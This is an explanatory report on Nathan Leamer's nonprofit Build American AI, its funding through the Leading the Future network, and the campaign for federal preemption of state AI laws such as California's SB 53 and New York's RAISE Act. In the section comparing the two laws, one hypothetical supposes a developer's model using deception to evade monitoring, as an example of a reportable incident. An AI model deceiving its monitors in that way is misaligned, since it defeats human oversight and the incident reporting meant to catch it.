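# Nathan Leamer and Build American AI's campaign against state AI regulation

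## Who Nathan Leamer is, and how Build American AI is organised and funded

Nathan Leamer is an American technology-policy advocate and the executive director of Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for one federal standard on artificial intelligence in place of separate state laws. The group belongs to the Leading the Future network of political organisations, whose known funding comes almost entirely from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Leamer took the job in November 2025, about three months after the network launched.

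The group wants federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. One law it could override is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, as the payments-industry news site The Paypers (2026) noted in *New York RAISE Act*. If Congress preempted state rules on frontier AI safety, California could no longer enforce that deadline. Developers might then face a similar federal reporting requirement, a weaker one, or none, depending on what Congress put in its place.

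Leamer usually calls the present situation a "patchwork", meaning that many differing state AI laws apply at once. He told Semafor in December 2025 that this patchwork hampers industry and hurts the US economy. The next month he signed a coalition letter, published by the taxpayer lobby group CCAGW (2026), asking Congress for "temporary" preemption while it worked on a lasting national approach.

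### Leamer's career

Leamer has a background in free-market telecoms and technology policy. After Calvin College he worked in the Michigan House of Representatives and for the Republican congressman Justin Amash, then at Generation Opportunity, an advocacy group aimed at millennials. He spent two years at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, where he managed government relations and wrote about emerging technology. He then became a policy adviser to Ajit Pai, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting and telecommunications. The Benton Institute's *FCC Chairman Ajit Pai Announces Staff Appointments* describes this appointment and his earlier career. Leamer left while Pai was still chairman, and RBR's *Pai Appoints Swarztrauber To Policy Advisor Position* names Leamer's successor.

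He then became vice president of public affairs at Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, according to his contributor page at the Regulatory Transparency Project, *Nathan Leamer*. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded Targeted Victory, is now one of the two heads of Leading the Future, and Build American AI's legal president, Jill Barclay, used to be a managing director at the firm. *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traced these and several other moves between the consultancy and the AI campaign. Leamer has also run his own company, Fixed Gear Strategies, according to his author page at the magazine Reason, *Nathan Leamer*.

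Before Build American AI, Leamer's main platform was the Digital First Project, which describes its work as closing the digital divide and promoting market-friendly policy. Under its name he answered the Trump administration's request for advice on a federal AI Action Plan on 14 March 2025. Leamer (2025), in *Comment to the Record on the Development of an AI Action Plan*, asked for more American chip production and data-centre capacity, federal purchasing that favours open and interoperable systems, and measures against dependence on Chinese technology. He noted that a single company supplied over 90% of the advanced AI chips in US data centres, treated this as a weakness, and spent much of the document arguing for more competition among hardware suppliers. He did not mention state AI laws, though this may mean little, since the administration was asking about federal action. The comment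 does show that he was already focused on China and data centres before he ran a campaign for preemption.

Digital First is not a legal entity. Leamer told Transformer that it is "a project within American Resolve", a nonprofit that Stephen DeMaura set up in 2022 while he was a vice president at Targeted Victory. According to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, American Resolve paid Targeted Victory $200,405 of the $266,405 it spent in 2022 and $344,038 of the $399,473 it spent in 2023, or about 82% of its spending over the two years. Transformer concluded that the nonprofit appeared to be a channel for funding Targeted Victory. The tax filings confirm where the money went, but they don't show who donated it or what the donors expected in return. Leamer responded by accusing Transformer's own funders of "an ideological crusade to stop American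 leadership in AI". In the statement Transformer printed, he did not dispute the figures or list the donors to Digital First, American Resolve or Build American AI.

### Why the network has both a super PAC and a nonprofit

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums urging people to vote for or against a candidate. It may not coordinate with candidates, and it must report its donors and the amounts they give to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby and pay for issue advertising, which promotes a policy without asking for a vote. It does not have to name its donors publicly, which is why Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* called it a "dark money" organisation when it launched in October 2025.

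The two kinds of advertising can be similar. A nonprofit's issue ad may name a candidate and comment on how well or badly that person is doing on AI. If the ad avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file an annual tax return stating how much it raised in total, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. (Election law adds some reporting for broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before a vote.) Suppose a state legislator who wrote an AI safety law runs for Congress. If the super PAC tells voters to reject her, anyone can look up who paid, but the nonprofit can tell the same voters that they will lose jobs because of her law without the public being able to find out who funded the ad.

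The nonprofit is better suited than the super PAC to pressing Congress and state legislatures between elections, and to taking money from donors who don't want to be named in a filing. The super PAC can promise to help politicians win elections or threaten to oppose them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the writer Molly White's tracker of political money, gives a less flattering reason for using both: passing money through several committees and a nonprofit obscures where it came from.

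Moffatt runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, who worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. The committees are also split by party, with Think Big spending in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. In August 2026 the nonprofit Build American AI announced another super PAC, Building the Future, to back candidates who favour data centres. Leamer, who runs the nonprofit, told Transformer in a text message in May 2026 that the funders "all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who "run LTF which funds my crew BAAI". A Leading the Future spokesman told the same outlet that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make all decisions on candidates, policy and operations.

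The model for all this is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for which Vlasto is also a spokesperson. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as collecting a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation the industry dislikes, and giving generously to friends and possible friends in both parties. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars this way in 2024. An allied group, Stand With Crypto, graded candidates on their support for the industry. Build American AI has a candidate questionnaire, which Transformer took as a hint that it might grade candidates too.

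### Who has paid for it

Reported totals for the network's funding differ by a factor of more than two, largely because its leaders count money that does not appear in any public filing. Fortune (2025) reported the announcement of a $100 million fund at the launch in August 2025. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.3 million in receipts for the super PAC between 15 August and 31 December 2025, including about $210,000 in bank interest.

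NOTUS reported that on the day of that filing, the network put its fundraising for the second half of 2025 at $125 million, this time counting its other super PACs and its nonprofit side. Think Big and American Mission raised only $750,000 from outside donors in those months, which leaves roughly $74 million that the super PACs' filings don't account for. Some of it may have gone to nonprofits and some may have been unpaid pledges, but the filings don't show which.

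The gifts below are the ones on the public record, as Leading the Future, NOTUS and Citation Needed list them.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | 22 August 2025 |
| Perplexity (AI search company) | Leading the Future | $100,000 | 22 August 2025 |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |
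| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |
| Ron Conway (venture capitalist) | Think Big | $500,000 | 21 October 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises (firm of the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale) | American Mission | $250,000 | By 31 December 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | 11 February 2026 |

They total $75.85 million. The super PAC's filing lists $12.5 million each beside the names of Andreessen and Horowitz, the firm's founders, for August 2025, but those entries divide up the firm's $25 million, so adding them would count the same money twice. Citation Needed's total for the network, $80.8 million, appears to double-count the $5 million that Leading the Future passed to Think Big.

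The Brockmans' total is less certain. The tracker records only their $25 million from September 2025, but Stan's (2026) article in The Next Web, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, links to the outlet's earlier story about a second $25 million, so $25 million is best read as a minimum. Stan reported on 5 November 2026 that Leading the Future finished the midterms with just over $20 million in the bank.

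Much less is public about Build American AI's money. Leading the Future gave it $500,000 on 9 October 2025, according to the super PAC's own filing, though NOTUS's wording suggests $5 million. Even so, the nonprofit planned from the start to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, and it soon announced a $10 million campaign for preemption. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, but no public filing confirms that figure.

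The network claimed to have $70 million in hand at the end of 2025, and its three super PACs held about $50 million of that. The other $20 million or so was presumably on the nonprofit side. If so, Build American AI was already well funded within weeks of Leamer's arrival, and hardly any of its money had come from the super PAC whose donors are known. The sources of the rest are not public.

### OpenAI's connection

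Filings show that Leading the Future has received gifts from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, but none from the company, though news reports often call the group "OpenAI-backed". In February 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that the company would not follow a rival developer in donating to a political group anytime soon. He said in an interview that OpenAI was giving to neither political action committees nor 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, CNN). OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, states that the company has made no donations to any super PAC, that the Brockmans support Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directs the group's activities nor has visibility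 into its operations.

A month earlier, Leamer had given a different account. "I'm funded by four separate entities … OpenAI is just one of them", he wrote to Transformer on 3 May, and he later referred to "corporate funders". Transformer published the messages in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, along with two denials. Leading the Future's spokesman said that neither it nor any of its affiliates, including nonprofits, had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

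Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. That would fit the filings and the denials, but it fits less well with the word "corporate". Outsiders can't check, because the nonprofit's donor list is private. The denial about the Brockmans covers only direct gifts. The couple gave half of what Leading the Future received from donors in 2025, and the super PAC sent $500,000 to Build American AI four weeks after their money arrived. OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane was consulted when the super PAC was getting started, but says he has no current involvement.

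### The rival network, Public First

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a competing network, Public First, later in 2025. It supports stronger AI safeguards and opposes preempting state laws. Like the network it competes with, it combines a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, with super PACs. Jobs and Democracy is for Democratic races, Defending Our Values is for Republican ones, and a third super PAC works with both parties.

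Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the group on 12 February. A second $20 million followed on 21 July, when Anthropic (2026) stated that neither donation may be used to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money in May. His donation has no such limit because it went to the Public First super PAC, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported.

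Public First Action's organisers claimed to have raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about three quarters of the total came from others. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) and, like Build American AI, has no duty to name its donors.

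## The arguments for a single federal standard and for beating China, with the objections

Leamer makes two main arguments for federal preemption. One is that AI is a national business and differing state rules make it needlessly expensive, particularly for small companies. The other is that if America slows down, China will take the lead, harming American jobs and security. Evidence for one argument does little to support the other, so each needs to be checked separately.

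### The comparison with the internet

Leamer argues that Congress should set one rule for AI services because they cross state lines. A company that runs a chatbot from a data centre in Virginia may have users in all fifty states, and it can't easily build a different chatbot for each. Drawing on his time at the FCC, Leamer compares this with the internet. He also invokes the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which lets Congress regulate trade between states.

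Congress almost certainly has the power to do this for commercial AI services. R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* makes the constitutional argument at greater length, saying that American federalism divides responsibilities among several governments and is not the same as states' rights. But the power has limits. Alvarez (2025) objected in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that the moratorium Congress considered in 2025 would have stopped state legislatures from deciding how their own judges use AI to draft opinions. That has little to do with interstate trade, and a more careful law could leave it to the states.

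The Commerce Clause permits Congress to act, but Leamer still needs a reason to think one rule would work better than several. He offers the history of the internet as that reason. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, puts the point more strongly than he does. It credits America's lead in technology to the Clinton administration's light-touch federal approach, under which digital commerce was to follow "consistent principles across state, national, and international borders".

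Federal internet policy displaced state law on some subjects but left it in place on many others. The Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped states from taxing internet access. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. But every state has its own law on when a company must tell customers about a data breach, and many have their own privacy laws. American internet companies became the largest in the world while states were adding these rules.

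The FCC's record under Ajit Pai, the chairman Leamer advised, also fits the analogy poorly. In 2017 the commission repealed the federal net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and tried to forbid states from writing their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but threw out the blanket ban on state rules. The judges reasoned that the FCC had given up the authority over broadband that it needed to stop the states. California kept its net neutrality law, so internet providers never had the single national rule that the analogy implies. The case doesn't show whether a federal AI law would survive in court, because Congress has far more power to override states than an agency does.

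The tax law is a closer precedent for what Leamer wants, because it blocked state action without imposing a federal tax instead. Alvarez answers that the law dealt with one well-defined activity and had an expiry date, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have covered state AI rules on hiring, housing, health care and elections. She is right about the difference in scope, but the expiry date didn't keep the tax ban temporary. Congress passed the ban for three years in 1998, kept extending it, and made it permanent in 2016.

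### What "one standard" could mean

Congress could override state AI laws without replacing them, suspend them under a moratorium for some years while it worked on federal rules, or replace them with federal duties. California, for example, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. If Congress overrode that requirement without replacing it, the legal duty to publish would disappear. If Congress suspended it, the duty would return after the moratorium unless Congress had acted by then. If Congress replaced it with a federal duty, developers might publish much the same document under a different law.

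Leamer has clearly endorsed a moratorium, since the "temporary" preemption in the January 2026 coalition letter amounts to one. The full text is in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The signatories wrote that existing laws would continue to apply and that their approach was "not about leaving AI unregulated". But they did not say how long the moratorium should last, which state laws it should cover, or what should happen if it expired before Congress had agreed on anything.

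He has also praised the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which doesn't settle much either. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, it covers seven areas, including child protection, intellectual property and workforce development. None of the seven is catastrophic risk from frontier models, which the California and New York laws address. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the framework asks Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and to create a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The dispute is over which burdens are undue, so people who want very different laws could support that wording.

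Leamer is vaguest about what a federal standard would require of AI developers. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* includes a proposal with one possible set of requirements. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, or face penalties. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

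This would end the patchwork for frontier developers as completely as a law that imposed no duties. Yet in *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, an opinion article in The Daily Wire, Leamer attacked Anthropic for lobbying "at the state and federal level" for testing mandates, reporting requirements and oversight. If he would oppose those duties even in a single federal law, his main objection is to the duties themselves, and the patchwork is secondary. Neither the letter nor the article names a safety duty he wants Congress to impose on American developers.

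Many of his opponents would accept some preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act, a bill that joins preemption to federal duties, the best federal framework for frontier safety so far. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides too many state laws. Daniel Didech, the lead state House sponsor of Illinois's frontier AI law, told NBC News that states "shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best. *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, from the Center for American Entrepreneurship, quotes his remark in support of one standard. But Didech wanted federal regulation of catastrophic risks, and he sponsored a state law in its absence rather than have states wait for it.

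If a moratorium gave the industry most of what it wanted, the industry would have less reason to help pass the federal rules that were supposed to follow. Supporters can reasonably reply that if states keep legislating while Congress argues, companies will spend money complying with rules that may soon disappear. Lawsuits are a slow alternative, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted, because each one can challenge only one law and the plaintiff must prove it unconstitutional. But Alvarez argues that legal conflict is often what gets Congress to act. Section 230 came after courts had reached contradictory decisions about platforms' liability. She adds that the technology companies now complaining about a patchwork of state laws have often opposed federal privacy bills that would have overridden some of those laws.

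The DuckDuckGo founder Gabriel Weinberg rejects the goal of uniformity in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. He argues that legislatures working in parallel will try ideas that a single regulator would miss, so Congress should set minimum protections and let states go further. States could then keep experimenting, but companies would still face many of the differences that Leamer complains about, and whether those differences matter depends on how much they cost.

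### The cost of complying with California and New York

The coalition letter makes the usual cost argument, that differing rules make companies duplicate legal work and customers pay for it through higher prices. It argues that large firms can absorb the expense but startups can't, so the patchwork protects incumbents. Reason (2025) made the same argument and suggested that this helps explain why Anthropic is calling for regulation. The letter contains no estimate of the cost or example of a startup that has had to pay it.

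This argument applies poorly to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The staff analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and described its targets as developers of the most powerful and expensive models.

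Very few companies qualify. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models exceeded the computing threshold as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is almost certainly higher, since leading developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. But a five-person company that builds an app on someone else's model falls far below the threshold.

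The claim that small companies are safe has two exceptions. First, Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that some duties apply to every frontier developer whatever its revenue, so a startup with rich investors and few customers would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Second, the computing total includes later modifications to a model, so Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that retrain or substantially alter frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

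For the companies that do qualify, the two sets of duties compare as follows.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish, follow and review yearly | The same |
| Transparency report for each new frontier model | Required | The same |
| Summaries of risks from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, to the Department of Financial Services |
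| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report where death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Registration (large developers) | None | Ownership and contact details every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None specific to frontier AI |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

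New York and California require the same contents in the frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Where the laws differ, a company can comply with both by following the stricter one. Suppose a developer establishes that its model has used deception to evade monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe but puts nobody in immediate danger. It has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. It could send both states much the same report within 72 hours.

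So the two laws duplicate some work but do not conflict. Both let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, if the state regulator accepts it as equivalent or stricter. Complying with the second state's law adds a registration form, a fee, a faster deadline and another set of officials to deal with, which a company with half a billion dollars in revenue can manage. Cooley's lawyers concluded that a harmonised approach to compliance was feasible, but warned that New York's regulator can add reporting requirements, which could make the laws diverge.

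Illinois has since gone further by requiring independent audits. The Center for American Entrepreneurship objects that no trusted method for such audits exists yet, so they could produce inconsistent or meaningless results. The objection is serious, but it would apply equally to a federal audit requirement. The less demanding duties have support even among free-market groups. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

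New York's decision to copy so much of SB 53 weakens the complaint about a patchwork, but it strengthens the coalition letter's objection that a few states could end up setting national standards in practice. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's rapid alignment an example of the "Sacramento Effect". The objection is fair on democratic grounds, because voters in Ohio have no say over the California legislators whose rules may shape the models used in Ohio. But it is nearly the opposite of saying that the states can't agree, and Leamer tends to conflate the two when he talks about a patchwork.

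His cost argument is stronger against laws on how businesses use AI, because those can apply to small firms. A ten-person company selling hiring software in a dozen states might have to prepare different notices and risk assessments for each. Alvarez, who opposes preemption, concedes that small firms' worries "may not be baseless", though she expects large companies to gain at least as much from removing state laws.

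How bad the problem gets depends on which bills become law. The letter refers to hundreds of state AI bills, but many fail or are narrowed. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that by June 2026 states had backed away from broad AI regulation and were passing narrower laws, on subjects such as chatbots used by children. Colorado, which had passed one of the broadest laws, was about to replace it. A federal law limited to business uses where states make incompatible demands would answer the small-firm argument and leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place.

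### Would state laws hand the lead to China?

Leamer's Daily Wire article contains a better argument than the slogan about beating China. He concedes that America's closed models, which customers can use but not download, are ahead, but he worries about price. Most businesses don't need the best model, he argues, and one with 80% of the capability at 20% of the cost would win far more customers. China could then supply the world's default AI without building the best. The percentages are illustrative, and he cites no data for them. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) had made a similar case the previous October, arguing that Beijing is trying to spread its technology cheaply and efficiently while America tries to build the best.

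In his 2025 comment to the White House, Leamer cited reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had built models competitive with OpenAI's and Anthropic's without the most advanced American chips. CSIS gives the purported cost of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, as only $6 million, but adds that the total cost of the computing that led to it seems to have been much higher. So a Chinese lab could get close to the leaders, though perhaps not as cheaply as the $6 million figure implied. This example is from early 2025, so it doesn't show how wide the gap is now.

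Leamer has a reasonable case, then, that cheap Chinese models could win customers from American ones, but he offers very little to show that state laws would help them do it. His article names no state law that has delayed an American model or lost its developer a customer. By his own account, Chinese models appeal to customers because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Overriding SB 53 would spare the largest American developers some paperwork, but it is hard to see how that would noticeably lower the price of their models. Some of the measures in his 2025 comment, such as cheaper access to computing for startups and more competition among chip suppliers, address the problem more directly.

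Some of the paperwork that state laws require serves Leamer's goal of beating China. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A Chinese lab that stole the weights of a leading American model could immediately close much of the gap. Leamer wants stronger protection against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's outputs, and tougher enforcement against chip smuggling.

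As with costs, his argument would be stronger against restrictions on the use of AI. He wants American AI to spread quickly, and state rules that discouraged hospitals or employers from adopting it could slow that down. But his article targets Anthropic's frontier safety proposals. He accuses the company of using the Chinese threat to justify rules that only it could navigate, and of implicitly wanting broad limits on open models, though he quotes no proposal for such limits. By his own summary, Anthropic counts domestic adoption and global distribution among the four fronts of the competition, so he and the company agree more on the importance of spreading AI than his tone suggests. His own side's motives are open to the same suspicion, since the known donors to his network have large investments in Anthropic's competitors.

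Conservatives have challenged him on adoption too. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) argues that China can order people to use AI, but America has to persuade them. She cites surveys in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful. In another survey, 81% of respondents were more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. She concludes that Congress should pass federal standards first and then override state laws that conflict with them. She thinks removing protections before replacing them would reduce trust and slow adoption.

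Her evidence is suggestive at best. People who tell a pollster that regulation would increase their trust may not use AI more once a law passes, and the difference between Chinese and American attitudes could have many causes. Her evidence also doesn't show that SB 53 has led anyone to try a chatbot. But she has given a mechanism and some data, which is more than Leamer has given for the claim that state laws slow America down. China also regulates AI, and since 2023 has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government.

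### Jobs in middle America

Leamer also argues that AI brings jobs to middle America. His Daily Wire article, his 2025 comment and the coalition letter give no figures for this and name no town or employer that has gained. The claim is most plausible for data centres, which need many builders for a year or two but a much smaller permanent staff. A county might welcome that work, and the tax revenue could matter more than the permanent jobs.

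Even if the jobs are real, they are a weak reason to override AI safety laws. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act restricts where anyone may build a data centre. Decisions about land, water and electricity do, and a federal law could override every state rule on frontier models without changing any zoning decisions. To connect jobs with preemption, Leamer would have to show that state AI laws reduce demand for AI services enough to stop companies building, or say that he also wants Congress to override local decisions about data centres.

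## The push in Congress and the White House, 2025 to 2026

Republicans in Congress first tried to override state AI laws before Build American AI existed. In the summer of 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. Senate rules require such a bill to deal with spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. States that regulated AI companies heavily would have lost access to $500 million in new money for AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Democrats thought the text also threatened the $42.45 billion already in the broadband programme.

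Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress. Those counts come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which gives Democrat Maria Cantwell's account. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, discussed softer wording with Cruz but then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. Blackburn argued that Congress should pass its own laws on children's online safety and privacy before blocking state laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

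The senators were less united than the 99-1 vote suggests. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision, as MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reported. Cruz voted to remove it even though it was his own, presumably because he knew he would lose. Many of the 99 might well have accepted a shorter moratorium or one combined with federal rules.

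The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August, too late to affect the vote, and its nonprofit was still a plan in September. According to Newstalk ZB's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in midterms*, the founders wanted the nonprofit to counter "anti-innovation narratives" and help rate lawmakers on AI. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI, called the super PAC a "Hail Mary pass" by an industry that had just lost in Congress.

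### The White House's complaint about Leading the Future

The network and the Trump administration both wanted preemption, but they did not start out as allies. Leading the Future's founders launched it without consulting the White House and planned to support Democrats as well as Republicans. One of the network's two heads, Josh Vlasto, had been Chuck Schumer's press secretary. In October 2025 a White House official told NBC News that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the president's blessing and that its donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". *White House Warns Silicon Valley Donors Over Bipartisan AI Super PAC*, an article on the technology site Techstrong, quoted both remarks.

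Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* pointed out that Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman had also given money to Trump's side. The official was therefore warning some of the president's own backers. The official objected to helping Democrats win seats, but the two sides still agreed about state AI laws. Leamer, a Republican who had advised Trump's FCC chairman, took over the nonprofit the following month. His background may have made relations easier, and by 18 November he was at the White House.

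### The $10 million campaign and the defence bill

Leamer posted a photograph of himself there that day and said he had come to discuss "the need for a national AI framework". The same day, Trump posted on social media calling for one federal standard instead of 50 state ones. He urged Congress to put it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, or pass it separately.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* noted that Trump's endorsement came shortly after Leamer's visit. The timing is weak evidence that Leamer persuaded him, because many others were telling Trump the same thing. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the push to add preemption to the defence bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had also argued for preemption, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance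 Journal (2025).

On 24 November Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign through Build American AI. *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, a CNBC story reprinted by Newsio, reported plans for television, digital and social media advertising, plus 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week, an average of about 19 for each of the 535 members of Congress. Leamer described the campaign as a platform for Americans "excited about the future of AI" to contact their representatives, and said there was "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach.

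Opponents claimed public support too. In a letter two days later, about 80 House Democrats, including Matsui (2025), cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. Either side could cite that result, since people can want AI rules without minding whether Congress or a state writes them. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, told CNBC on the day of the launch that he also wanted a federal standard eventually. He objected to stopping the states before Congress had produced one.

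The campaign asked people to urge Congress to support a provision whose text had not been published. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to add preemption to the defence bill, though neither chamber had included it in the version it passed. According to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which opposed the measure, Scalise had not released any wording or said how long preemption would last. Some proposals circulating in Congress included a narrow set of federal standards to replace the state laws.

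The House Democrats complained that Republicans were using a must-pass bill to avoid public debate and the usual committee work. A supermajority of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted to oppose any preemption in the defence bill. Several Republican lawmakers and governors also opposed it, as did members of the defence committees in both chambers.

On 2 December Scalise gave up on passing preemption in the annual defence bill. He told reporters that he still wanted preemption, but that it was something "you have to build a separate coalition on", PYMNTS reported. The defence bill usually passes with votes from both parties, and keeping preemption in would have endangered that majority for an idea the Senate had rejected five months earlier.

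Transformer blamed the defeat on the supporters' opening offer to block state laws without a serious federal standard in return. That offer had united child-safety groups, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders against them. Late in the fight Leamer endorsed a broader framework, which Transformer thought people would have considered too expansive six months earlier. If that is right, his side was already making concessions while his advertisements were running. But Scalise gave up only eight days into the campaign, a period that included Thanksgiving, so the defeat is a poor test of whether the advertising could work.

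### What Trump's executive order could do

Trump then turned to an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies. A draft had leaked in November, and the White House had apparently put it on hold, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Transformer had predicted that Trump would be wary of advice from people like Leamer after the defeat in Congress, but Trump signed the order on 11 December, nine days after Scalise's announcement. The main instructions in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) were:

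| Official | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce secretary | Make states with listed laws ineligible for certain broadband money, as far as federal law allows | 90 days |
| FCC chairman | Begin considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |
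| Federal Trade Commission chairman | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 90 days |
| Sacks and the president's science adviser | Draft a preemption bill for Congress | None |

None of this repeals a state law. California can keep enforcing SB 53 unless a court strikes it down or a federal rule validly overrides it. The attorney general's task force can sue to overturn the law, but it has to win. The FCC can write a rule only where Congress has given it authority, a limit it ran into when it tried to stop states from passing net neutrality laws.

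Both sides acknowledged the limits of an executive order. Pat Garofalo said in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) that such an order "can't wipe out enacted state laws". James Czerniawski welcomed the order in the Consumer Choice Center's *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*, but called it "a bridge" and asked lawmakers to follow it with a national framework.

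The funding conditions could put more immediate pressure on states. Broadband Breakfast expected states and territories to have $21 billion left over after paying to build their networks, and Trump wanted to withhold this money from states with onerous AI laws. He also told agencies to consider limiting other grants to states that promised not to enforce such laws. A governor might make that promise even if the administration would have lost in court.

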